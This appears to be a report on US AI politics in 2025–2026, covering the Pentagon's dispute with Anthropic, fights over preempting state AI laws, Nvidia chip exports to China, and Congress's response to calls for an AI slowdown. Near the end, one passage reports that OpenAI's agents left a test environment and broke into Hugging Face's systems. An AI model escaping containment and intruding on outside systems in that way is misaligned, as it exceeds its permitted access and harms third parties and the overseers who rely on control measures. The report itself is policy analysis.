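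The judges and outside groups did not split strictly by party. President Biden nominated Lin, and Trump nominated both judges in the appeals court majority, but President George H. W. Bush nominated the dissenter, Karen LeCraft Henderson. She wrote that the law does not treat "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply-chain risk, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs for Anthropic from the American Civil Liberties Union, the libertarian Cato Institute, retired military officers and a group of Catholic theologians. Dean Ball, who helped draft Trump's AI Action Plan, joined another brief for the company.

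### One ideological network?

Hegseth's mention of effective altruism reflected a wider charge that AI safety advocates belong to a single ideological network. The movement tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good, and its members took up AI risk early. Its largest funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has supported many AI safety organizations. Most of Coefficient Giving's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who has given tens of millions of dollars to Democratic campaigns. Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic, which has hired several former Biden officials.

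A message from Amodei to staff, leaked in March 2026, lent support to the idea of a party divide. He wrote that the administration disliked Anthropic because "we haven't donated to Trump" and because the company had not praised Trump as one would praise a dictator. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), he apologized for the tone and said the message did not reflect his considered views.

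But the movement's money does not all come from one side. Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015, and Vitalik Buterin, a cryptocurrency founder, later gave it much more. Anthropic funds a campaign group that backs candidates of both parties. Some people outside the network also share its members' fears. Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, who signed the 2025 statement against superintelligence, came to the issue from the populist right. Common funders may help explain why many safety groups propose similar policies, and they are a reason to check who paid for a study, but they do not show whether a model is dangerous.

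### Whether the public noticed

The Axios Harris ratings suggest that the political fight had not affected Anthropic's reputation when the fight peaked. Anthropic ranked 15th of 100 companies and OpenAI 68th. Republicans had come to rate OpenAI 12 points higher than Democrats did, while Anthropic's scores in the two parties were only 1 point apart. The average gap among the ten best-rated companies was 2.3 points, according to The Harris Poll's *The 2026 Axios Harris Poll 100 Corporate Reputation Rankings* (2026).

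Respondents rated the companies between February 13 and March 3, according to the methodology published by Axios (2026), so the figures can't reflect any reaction to the March 4 letter, and many respondents probably answered before Trump's order of February 27. John Gerzema, the pollster's chief executive, said that every AI company in the group except Anthropic had shifted to the right. But Anthropic was new to the ranking in 2026 (The Washington Times, 2026), so it has no earlier score for comparison. The ranking requires only about 325 ratings per company, so a 1-point gap could easily be due to chance.

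OpenAI's 12-point partisan gap is harder to dismiss, but it is weak evidence of how the parties view AI safety. Gaps also widened for Nvidia, Meta, TikTok and X, which suggests that Republicans and Democrats were reacting to technology companies in general, or to those companies' closeness to Trump.

Two polls taken about two weeks apart covered the Pentagon dispute more directly. Morning Consult's *Flash Survey* (2026) questioned adults on February 25, two days before Trump's post, and found that 56% had heard little or nothing about the dispute. Among those who knew of it, 57% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans considered penalizing Anthropic to be government overreach. The parties were closer on the general principle, with 73% of Democrats and 65% of Republicans saying technology companies have a responsibility to limit how their products are used, even against the government's wishes.

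From March 8 to 12, after the posts and the designation, Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) described the dispute to registered voters and asked whose side they took. Democrats chose Anthropic over Hegseth by 78% to 4%, while Republicans chose Hegseth by 62% to 14%, leaving a 64-point gap between the parties in support for Anthropic. Events may explain some of the increase from the earlier poll, but the questions also differed. The later poll included people who had never heard of the dispute, and it gave every respondent a party cue by naming Hegseth. It therefore shows how voters divide when they learn who is on each side, and they may divide differently without that information.

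Some people did notice. Transformer reported that Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store the day after Trump's order, and that people deleted ChatGPT at nearly four times the usual rate after OpenAI's Pentagon deal. These figures don't measure the users' politics.

An experiment by DiGiuseppe and Robison shows how easily an AI product can be linked to either party. In December 2025 and January 2026, 2,144 Americans each had a conversation in which ChatGPT tried to correct an economic misconception they held. Beforehand, some read a warning that ChatGPT's training data was skewed toward the opposing party and saw a picture of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party (Trump for Democrats, Nancy Pelosi for Republicans). The warning cut ChatGPT's persuasive effect by 28%, with no significant difference between the parties. Without a warning,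 Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think ChatGPT was biased against their party, but most people had no strong opinion. The experiment was about economics and measured only immediate reactions, so it does not show that such labels last or that they change views on AI regulation.

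## The fight over a federal override of state AI laws

Republican leaders in Washington have tried since 2025 to override state AI laws, a step known as preemption. Their first attempt was a clause in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the budget bill that contained President Trump's tax cuts. The clause would have stopped states and cities from "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI for ten years, except through laws that promoted AI or did not single it out (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The House passed the bill by 215 to 214 on May 22, 2025 (Hendrix and Lima-Strong, 2025, *US House Passes 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Laws*). Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who voted for it, later said she had not known about the clause and had thought she "was voting on taxes, energy, and border security", MeriTalk reported.

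### How the Senate reached 99 to 1

A budget bill can pass the Senate by a simple majority, but a Senate rule keeps out provisions that are mainly about policy rather than money. Senator Ted Cruz therefore revised the ban so that states would have to suspend their AI rules only if they wanted new money from a federal broadband program. Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now* explains that this change satisfied the Senate's parliamentarian, who interprets its rules. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors still opposed the moratorium. Some Republican senators valued their own states' AI laws and disliked putting popular broadband grants at risk, according to Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025). Republicans held 53 seats, so four of them could remove the provision if every Democrat also opposed it.

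Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee was one of the Republican critics. Her state's ELVIS Act protects musicians from AI copies of their voices. On Sunday, June 29, she and Cruz agreed to shorten the moratorium to five years and exempt laws on child safety and on artists' voices and likenesses. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* reports that the deal collapsed within about a day. Blackburn had accepted it partly because she thought it would help her Kids Online Safety Act get through Cruz's committee. That night LawAI, a legal research group, published an analysis suggesting that the text might not protect the laws she cared about. Critics pointed out that even exempted laws could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Advocacy groups sent LawAI's analysis to Senate leaders, while Steve Bannon and the conservative lawyer Mike Davis reportedly called Blackburn's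 office.

By late Monday she had abandoned the deal and joined Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, in an amendment to remove the whole provision. She said the provision "could allow Big Tech to continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives" (Hendrix, 2025, *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote*).

The Senate adopted the amendment by 99 to 1 after 4 a.m. on July 1. Senators were much more divided than the tally suggests. Cruz voted to remove his own provision, and the only no vote came from Thom Tillis of North Carolina, a Republican who opposed the entire budget bill. *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025) quotes Cruz as saying that the compromise would have "passed easily" if Blackburn had not backed out. Jim Steyer of the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media,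 who opposed the moratorium, also thought it might have survived only hours earlier. If Cruz was right, Blackburn's change of mind turned a probable win into a 99–1 defeat. Once she withdrew her support, his allies had little reason to go on record for a losing measure that many of their governors opposed.

The vote is good evidence that the Senate would not block state laws for years without federal rules to replace them, but poor evidence that senators opposed preemption itself. Blackburn objected that Congress had not yet passed its own protections. Cantwell welcomed the chance to write "a new federal framework", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. Blackburn later released a national AI proposal with the stated aim, in its full title, of eliminating "Regulatory Interstate Chaos".

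Transformer also doubts that the vote was a victory for AI safety in particular. Blackburn was willing to compromise as long as she believed that child-safety and likeness laws would survive, and many of the groups that helped defeat the moratorium cared mainly about such near-term harms. Transformer thinks a moratorium covering only laws against extreme risks, such as SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom had vetoed, would probably have passed.

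### The defense bill and the executive order

In November 2025 Republican leaders tried to add preemption of state AI laws to the must-pass annual defense bill. Trump called for "one Federal Standard instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes" and invoked China, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Scalise*. Republican governors Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, Spencer Cox of Utah and Ron DeSantis of Florida objected, according to Bloomberg Government's *Republican Governors Criticize Trump Push to Ban State AI Rules*. More than 290 state lawmakers signed a letter against the plan, according to *AI Law Preemption Dropped from NDAA* by Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigned against it. In early December House Majority Leader Steve Scalise conceded that the defense bill wasn't the "best place" for preemption. Axios' *What Trump could do next on state AI laws* (2025)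 called this a significant loss for Trump and David Sacks, then his AI adviser. The proposal never reached a vote, so there is no record of how many Republicans would have supported it.

The executive order Trump signed on December 11, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), gave the attorney general 30 days to create a task force whose only job would be to challenge state AI laws. The Commerce Department had 90 days to list "onerous" ones. States with laws on the list would lose access to leftover money from the broadband program, which the states together expected to total about $21 billion. Agencies were also to consider attaching similar conditions to their other grants.

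Two independent agencies also received assignments. The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state rules. The Federal Trade Commission was to explain when federal law against deceptive business practices overrides a state law that requires a model to alter truthful answers.

The order also calls for a bill from Congress that would spare state laws on child safety, data centers and state governments' own use of AI. But those exemptions apply only to the bill, not to the lawsuits or the funding conditions.

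Days before Trump signed the executive order, DeSantis said that a president can direct federal officials but cannot repeal a state law, according to the Washington Examiner. He also complained that Congress had offered no "coherent regulatory scheme", only a ban on state action. E&E News' *Trump goes to war with states over AI* reported that Republican lawmakers and AI developers praised the order, while Newsom called it a "con job". Truthout, a left-wing outlet, complained in *Why Are Dem Governors Staying Silent* that Republican governors had objected more loudly than Democratic ones. DeSantis went ahead with an "AI Bill of Rights" that included parental controls and privacy rules, according to Axios' *States defiant in face of Trump's AI executive order* (2025).

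### The order in court

Colorado's 2024 law against algorithmic discrimination was the only state law the order named, and it became the administration's first target. On April 24, 2026, the Justice Department moved to join a lawsuit that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had brought against the law. The department argued that the law violated the Constitution's equal protection guarantee by making companies prevent unintended differences in outcomes by race or sex while exempting some discrimination meant to advance diversity. In Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026), Assistant Attorney General Harmeet Dhillon objected to laws that make companies "infect their products with woke DEI ideology".

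The department's complaint did not discuss the law's effects on other states, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. So although the order's first objection was to a patchwork of rules, the first case under the new policy was about "woke AI". Jenner & Block also noted that the Commerce Department had missed its March 11 deadline and still not published its list of onerous laws.

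Colorado replaced the law before any court ruled. On May 14 Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed a version that relies mostly on notice, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Federal pressure may have contributed, but National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026) notes that Polis had expressed reservations when he signed the original.

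On July 1 the Federal Trade Commission voted 2–0 to seek comment on a statement that federal law implicitly overrides state laws like Colorado's original one to the extent they conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law. xAI has separately challenged a California law that makes developers disclose what is in their training data. A district court refused to block the law, and Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reports that California has asked an appeals court to uphold that decision.

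In November 2026 the Justice Department announced that it was folding its "prior AI Task Force", presumably the group the order had created to challenge state laws, into a new body. The new body's announced duties mostly concern crimes and other unlawful uses of AI, according to MeriTalk's *Justice Department Launches Super Intelligence Enforcement Task Force*.

### One standard or fifty

A developer trains a model once and sells it everywhere, so the strictest state can in effect set rules for the whole country. Supporters of preemption think setting national rules is a job for Congress, which has constitutional power over interstate commerce. Trump, Cruz and Representative Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, who chairs the House committee responsible for much technology policy, all want a single national standard. OpenAI's Sam Altman told Cruz's committee in 2025 that he could hardly imagine complying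 with 50 sets of rules.

Contradictory rules are a bigger problem than numerous ones, because a company facing two compatible rules can follow the stricter one. At a debate in December 2026, Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, gave the example of some online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages but restrict collection of the personal data needed to do so (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Schruers added that small firms might withdraw from states where compliance is too difficult.

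His group also estimates that preemption would improve federal finances by about $600 billion through 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and the estimate rests on the group's own assumptions. The group's count of state legislation is more reliable, with 1,134 AI bills introduced in 2025 and only 131 enacted. State laws differ less on the most advanced models, since New York rewrote its law to follow California's wording.

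Opponents' strongest argument is that preemption would leave people with no protection if Congress then did nothing. Blackburn and DeSantis made this argument, as did Megan Garcia, a Florida mother who is suing a chatbot maker over her son's suicide. Garcia wrote that the moratorium would give companies "a license to develop and market dangerous products with impunity". Others defended the states' authority as a principle. Greene called the moratorium "a pause for 10 years in federalism". In September 2026, 26 attorneys general from both parties asked Congress to require safety testing and incident reporting, and to ban preemption, according to Crowell & Moring's *State AG News* (2026).

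These positions reverse the parties' usual roles, in which Republicans defend state authority against Washington and Democrats are more comfortable with national rules. On AI, Republican governors resisted a Republican president, while most House Republicans voted for the moratorium. Republicans therefore split largely between state and federal officials. Governors have an interest in keeping their powers, whatever they think about AI.

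In Utah, for example, the White House called Republican legislator Doug Fiefia's frontier AI bill "unfixable" in February 2026 and helped defeat it, but in June he won a primary against a sitting Republican state senator with 69.5% of the vote, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Voters may have chosen him for other reasons, but the White House's opposition evidently did not ruin his standing with Republicans. He plans to introduce the bill again.

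### Two polls with opposite headlines

Within weeks of the executive order, two polls seemed to show that voters wanted opposite things. The polling firm Fabrizio Ward surveyed 1,000 registered voters from December 15 to 17, 2025, for the advocacy group Building America's Future. In that poll, 53% preferred one national standard set by the federal government, and 33% preferred to let each state set its own (Reyner, 2025). In January 2026 the Institute for Family Studies, a research group that had publicly warned against preemption, published a survey of almost 6,200 Americans. *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) reports that 62% of voters wanted states to be free to set rules for how businesses and households use AI.

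The two results are compatible. Fabrizio Ward made people choose between federal and state standards, while the institute asked about state authority without offering a federal standard as the alternative. A voter can want a national standard and still think states should be free to act. If the same people had answered both questions with these results, at least 15% would have agreed with both statements, because 62% and 53% add up to 115%.

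Neither question described the proposal the Senate had rejected, which would have blocked state laws without a federal standard to replace them. The Fabrizio Ward question included the promise of a standard, and Reyner's report presents the result as support for one that would "protect children and empower parents". Another industry-sponsored poll went further by giving respondents a reason to agree and none to disagree. TechNet (2025), a technology trade group, found that 69% of voters considered a single national standard important "so that AI start-ups and entrepreneurs can compete against bigger companies".

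In an experiment, the institute also randomly assigned each respondent a Democratic or Republican candidate with one position on AI, and asked whether that position would make them more or less likely to vote for the candidate. Republican candidates who supported "laws limiting state AI regulation" lost support among both Trump and Kamala Harris voters in the 17 states where Trump did best in 2024. They did not lose support in other states. Random assignment makes the comparison between positions credible, but as Toscano and Stone acknowledge, people are poor judges of what would change their vote. The wording matters here too, since it mentions what states would lose but not any federal rule they might gain.

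### Safety rules in exchange for preemption

In 2026 the debate in Congress moved from simply banning state AI laws to pairing a ban with federal requirements for developers. On June 4 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have required large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. It would also have barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*.

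Trahan was willing to accept an override that most of her party had opposed, but many other Democrats were not. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. A safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Fiefia and 202 other state lawmakers wrote that technology companies would use the freeze to challenge state measures in court. Transformer had predicted that a moratorium limited to extreme risks would pass. The draft, which Congress never voted on, came close to that idea and added federal rules, but it still met immediate resistance.

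The two sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. Its six original sponsors also include the Florida Republican Scott Franklin, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. It would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers regarding risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. States could still protect minors, regulate businesses that use AI and enforce general laws.

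On November 19, after Democrats won control of the next Congress, Trahan proposed to turn this ceiling on state rules into a floor. Federal law would override only state laws that were less protective. That would protect people in states with no AI law and let California go further, but companies would still face different rules in different states. Officials would also have to decide which law was more protective, which would be hard if a state required faster incident reports but imposed smaller fines than the federal law.

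Obernolte has not endorsed the change, and Trahan may go ahead without him, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The Russian newspaper Vedomosti reported that Obernolte hopes the House will pass the summer's bill before the new Congress meets on January 3, 2027. Trahan has less reason to hurry, because Democrats will have a large House majority in that Congress. They will also have 56 Senate seats, four short of the 60 that most bills need. Either version would also need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. Trump has ruled out federal AI regulation, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*

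## The dispute over selling AI chips to China

Republicans often argue that regulating AI would help China win the race, but Republicans in Congress have led a campaign to regulate what Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, may sell to China. Export controls reduce American companies' sales and require federal approval for individual deals, so the dispute tests whether wanting to beat China makes people oppose regulation in general.

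### How the controls work

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can require a license to export goods that have both civilian and military uses. Its Bureau of Industry and Security decides which chips need one. For the most powerful chips, it applies a "presumption of denial", meaning it normally refuses to license sales to China. Under case-by-case review, an applicant that meets the conditions has a real chance of getting a license. The bureau also keeps an Entity List of foreign companies, such as Huawei, that need licenses for products other buyers can get more easily.

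The bureau classifies chips mainly by total processing performance, a score that combines a chip's calculations per second with the precision of the numbers it uses. Nvidia's H100 and H200 each score about 16,000. Memory speed also counts, because a fast processor sits idle while waiting for data.

A fixed threshold lets companies design chips that fall just below it. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes how Nvidia did this after the Biden administration restricted its A100 and H100 in October 2022. Nvidia slowed the connections between chips from 600 gigabytes per second to 400 and offered China the slower versions as the A800 and H800. The Chinese company DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model. When the administration tightened the thresholds in 2023, Nvidia announced the H20, which calculates much more slowly but has fast memory,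 so it is good at running finished models.

Biden issued one last rule in January 2025 that would have limited how much computing power companies could install in most of the world, partly to stop Chinese companies from renting restricted chips abroad. The Trump administration abandoned the rule that year without enforcing it.

### Trump's approval of the H200

Trump's second administration restricted the H20, then reversed itself in July 2025. In August it let Nvidia sell the H20 and its competitor AMD sell a similar chip in China in return for 15% of the proceeds. In December, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, Trump agreed to allow the H200. The H200 has about the same processing power as the H100, which is roughly three to seven times as fast as the H20, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments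 to China*.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the new policy into effect on January 15, 2026. It allows case-by-case review for chips that score below 21,000 and have memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The seller must certify that the exports will not delay American orders, and its total shipments of the chip to China may not exceed half its shipments to American customers. The buyer must screen remote users, and an independent American laboratory must test samples before export.

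The government also takes 25% of the revenue. Such payments are legally doubtful. When the Congressional Research Service reviewed the earlier 15% deal, it noted that the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and that the 2018 law forbids the bureau from charging for licenses.

### Deny China chips, or keep it dependent?

Representative John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican who chairs the House select committee on China, argues for denying China computing power. He said in December 2025 that total computing power drives progress in AI, so an impressive Huawei chip matters little if Huawei cannot make enough copies of it. According to The Straits Times' *US lawmaker demands details on Trump’s decision to sell Nvidia H200 chips*, he also said that Huawei's recent gains came from a chip it had obtained illegally through shell companies, and that its next one would be worse because Chinese factories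 would have to make it. That July he had compared the roughly 200,000 AI processors that Huawei's manufacturing partner would make in 2025 with the more than 14 million that American companies planned to deploy.

Democrats have reached the same conclusion. Representative Gregory Meeks of New York and Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote that Congress meant the 2018 law to restrict exports that add significantly to another country's military potential. In a letter quoted in Fox News' *Democrats warn Trump green-lighting Nvidia AI chip sales could boost China’s military*, they pointed out that the Justice Department itself had called the H200 "integral to modern military applications".

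Huang and Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, favor controlled sales, as did David Sacks when he was Trump's AI adviser. Their best argument is that a ban gives Huawei a protected home market. Many Chinese developers prefer Nvidia's chips partly because they know CUDA, the software for programming them. While they use it, they depend on an American supplier and help pay for its research. A ban would push them to write software for Huawei's chips instead, and Huawei could later sell the whole system abroad. Huang also told reporters that restrictions had not slowed China, according to The Japan News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Visits Republicans as Debate over Intensifying AI Race* (2025).

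The disagreement depends on what a Chinese company would do without an American chip. If it would buy a Huawei chip instead, a ban mainly costs Nvidia revenue, but if Huawei has none to spare, the ban leaves China with less computing power. For the next few years, Epoch AI's estimates of China's chip shortage favor a ban. Huang's argument is stronger over a longer period, in which Huawei could use sales protected from American competition to improve its chips. His claim that controls have not slowed China is hard to test, because nobody knows how good Chinese models would be without the controls.

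China's government has also made dependence on American chips harder to achieve. Its drive for self-sufficiency in chips dates from 2014, before the American controls, and it raised security concerns about the H20 after Washington approved the chip's sale. *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026) notes that by January 2026 Sacks was saying China was "rejecting" the H200. Moolenaar has suggested a middle course of allowing only chips slightly better than those China can make in volume. These could compete with Huawei's products without adding much to what China can do.

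### What the license records showed

On November 19, 2026, Representative Brian Mast, a Florida Republican, used his powers as chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee to publish the department's license records. Companies had asked to sell China 3.4 million AI chips, and the department had approved more than 879,000, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). If every approved chip were as powerful as an H100, their combined computing power would equal nearly a fifth of what the Institute for Progress expected China to have in 2026.

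Mast's committee stressed that some buyers were on a Pentagon list of Chinese military companies. Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD are on it now, and they account for 272,000 of the approved chips, or 31%. But only Tencent, with 150,000, was on the list when officials approved the sales, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*. The Pentagon had briefly added the other three in February and restored them in June. The list is separate from the Entity List.

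The companies' risk ratings are a more serious problem. Nvidia and AMD rated the risk of diversion as "low" in every application, the committee said in a statement quoted by the conservative outlet RedState in *House Drops Nvidia AI Chip License Records* (2026). Yet the committee found that some of Nvidia's requests relied on possible smuggling fronts. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* reported that the Commerce Department defended its licensing by pointing to the security requirements in the January rule, and that Nvidia said the approvals came with strict conditions.

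Few of the chips reached China, and none had shipped by May. Nvidia booked $2.4 billion from H200 sales there in the three months to October, about 2.2% of its data center revenue, and has since stopped the shipments. These sales are too small to show whether selling chips makes China dependent.

### How Congress voted

In 2025 Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, tried to give American customers first claim on AI chips through his GAIN AI Act. Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support, and negotiators removed it from the annual defense bill. Supporters of export controls did better in 2026. The table draws on House Republican Cloakroom's *Monday, January 12th, 2026* (2026), Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) and Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*.

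| Date in 2026 | Bill | Where | Total vote | By party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 12 | Remote Access Security Act | Full House | 369–22 | Republicans 167–22, Democrats 202–0 |
| January 21 | AI Overwatch Act | House Foreign Affairs Committee | 42–2, one present | Both no votes and the "present" were Republican |
| March 26 | Chip Security Act | House Foreign Affairs Committee | 42–0 | No votes against |

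The Remote Access Security Act, sponsored by Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, would let the Commerce Department license the rental of chips over the internet. The Chip Security Act would require a way to verify where exported chips are. This verification could also help police a treaty ban. The bill's lead sponsors in the House are Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, and Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat. Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, is its lead sponsor in the Senate.

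Mast's AI Overwatch Act caused the most open conflict among Republicans. As introduced, it would have given Congress 30 days to block certain chip licenses, much as it can review foreign arms sales. Sacks opposed the bill and quoted a post that blamed it on "Never Trumpers" and former Obama and Biden staff. Nearly all the committee's Republicans ignored this party cue. Mast replied that Sacks could advise Trump to sell H200s, but that he himself would advise against it. Representative Darrell Issa, a California Republican, voted "present" after warning that Congress is "not a good regulator".

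The committee did split along party lines over an amendment from Gabe Amo, a Rhode Island Democrat, stating that H200 sales to China endanger national security. Republicans were willing to restrict future sales but not to condemn a decision Trump had already made. Meeks had introduced a separate bill to ban H200 sales outright, but the committee had not yet voted on it.

The 42–2 vote overstates how far Republicans were willing to oppose Trump. The bill's strictest limits covered Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are a generation ahead of the H200. Trump also says China should not have Blackwell chips. He could also veto a resolution to block a license.

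The administration was divided too. In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule on remote access. The department said in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and ordered the rule. In *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale took this wording as a sign of disagreement between agencies. The rule requires a license to send chips to any data center that will give Chinese companies more computing power than about 750 H100s provide. Biden's abandoned rule had addressed the same problem.

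### The Nvidia hearing and the defense bill

Huang testified to the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026. He had resigned in November after admitting an affair with Alice Huang, a former executive at Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer that officials were investigating over suspected chip smuggling. American officials suspect that she has ties to Chinese intelligence, which China denies. He told senators he did not believe she was a spy. Trump pressured Nvidia to reinstate him, and it did so after 11 days.

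Huang acknowledged that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, but he blamed a complicated supply chain and denied that the company had knowingly diverted any. He also said that "America must win the global AI competition", according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*. His critics would agree, but they draw the opposite conclusion about chip sales. Republican Pete Ricketts told him, "I don't believe a single word that you say", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia chief acknowledges chip smuggling to China*. Democrat Ruben Gallego accused him of selling out the country to keep the stock market high.

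The scandal added to the pressure for controls, but it cannot explain the votes in January and March. In a November 2026 YouGov Blue survey, conducted after the scandal broke, 64% supported pausing advanced chip sales during an investigation. The survey was sponsored by the Demand Progress Education Fund, a progressive advocacy group. People may also accept a temporary pause more readily than a permanent ban.

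Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that shortly before the hearing, the committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, gave the last approval needed to put three chip measures into the final defense bill. The measures are the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act, which targets the machines China needs to make its own chips. The Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, although Lau and colleagues had described an updated version as a permanent ban. Speaker Mike Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, both supported adding chip restrictions.

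None of the three was law in early December. Even if the defense bill passes, the final vote will show little about members' views on chips, because they will also be voting on the rest of military policy. The House version, which passed 219 to 206 in July, largely along party lines, had no comparable chip limits.

### Chinese models and the factions behind the positions

Rivalry with China has also led Republicans to propose limits on American companies' use of Chinese AI models. On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. According to The Record, the chairs named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor among the American companies using them. The chairs wanted to keep such models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to support American alternatives.

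They warned that American companies would need years to remove the models later. The argument for selling chips to China is similar, with the countries reversed. Both assume that customers find it hard to leave a technology once they have built on it. But the United States can stop shipping chips, while China cannot cut off a model that an American company has already downloaded.

These positions follow factions more closely than parties. Republican security hawks such as Mast, Moolenaar and Cotton want to deny China computing power and will accept federal licensing to do it. Parts of the populist right, including Steve Bannon, agree. The groups that backed the Overwatch Act included American Compass, a populist-right think tank, and Americans for Responsible Innovation, which had campaigned against preemption, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, advances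 AI Overwatch Act* (2026). Sacks, from the tech right, sided with Nvidia. AI companies' positions also follow their interests. Nvidia wants Chinese customers, while Anthropic, which competes with Chinese labs, wants tighter controls.

Democrats have been more united than Republicans, perhaps partly because the strictest rules began under Biden and Trump relaxed them. Wanting to beat China does not reliably predict whether a politician opposes regulation, because hawks accept rules that they expect to harm China most. Their votes on chips do not show that they would accept safety rules for American AI developers.

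## Congress and the slowdown warnings of September 2026

The votes on chip exports showed that many Republicans are willing to regulate sales to China. In September 2026, Congress faced pressure to do something harder, which was to regulate how American companies develop AI. Some of that pressure came from the companies themselves.

### The warnings and the replies

Pressure had been building since July 21, when OpenAI disclosed that its agents had left a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented", according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026).

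On September 8 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, quit the industry. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build self-improving systems, according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*. Four days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, urging AI companies to increase their models' capabilities more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI said within hours that they agreed. So did Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*

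Republican leaders quickly rejected the warnings. Speaking in Ireland on September 13, President Trump blamed "negative forces" for "bringing up things that won't happen", Basu reported. The next day he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and called an AI takeover a hoax. House Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN that the United States would lose the race to China if Congress held an emergency session to regulate AI. On September 15 he said of the companies, "They can self-police, they can self-regulate", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). He objected to a moratorium but not to a slowdown that companies chose for themselves.

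### Can the labs slow themselves?

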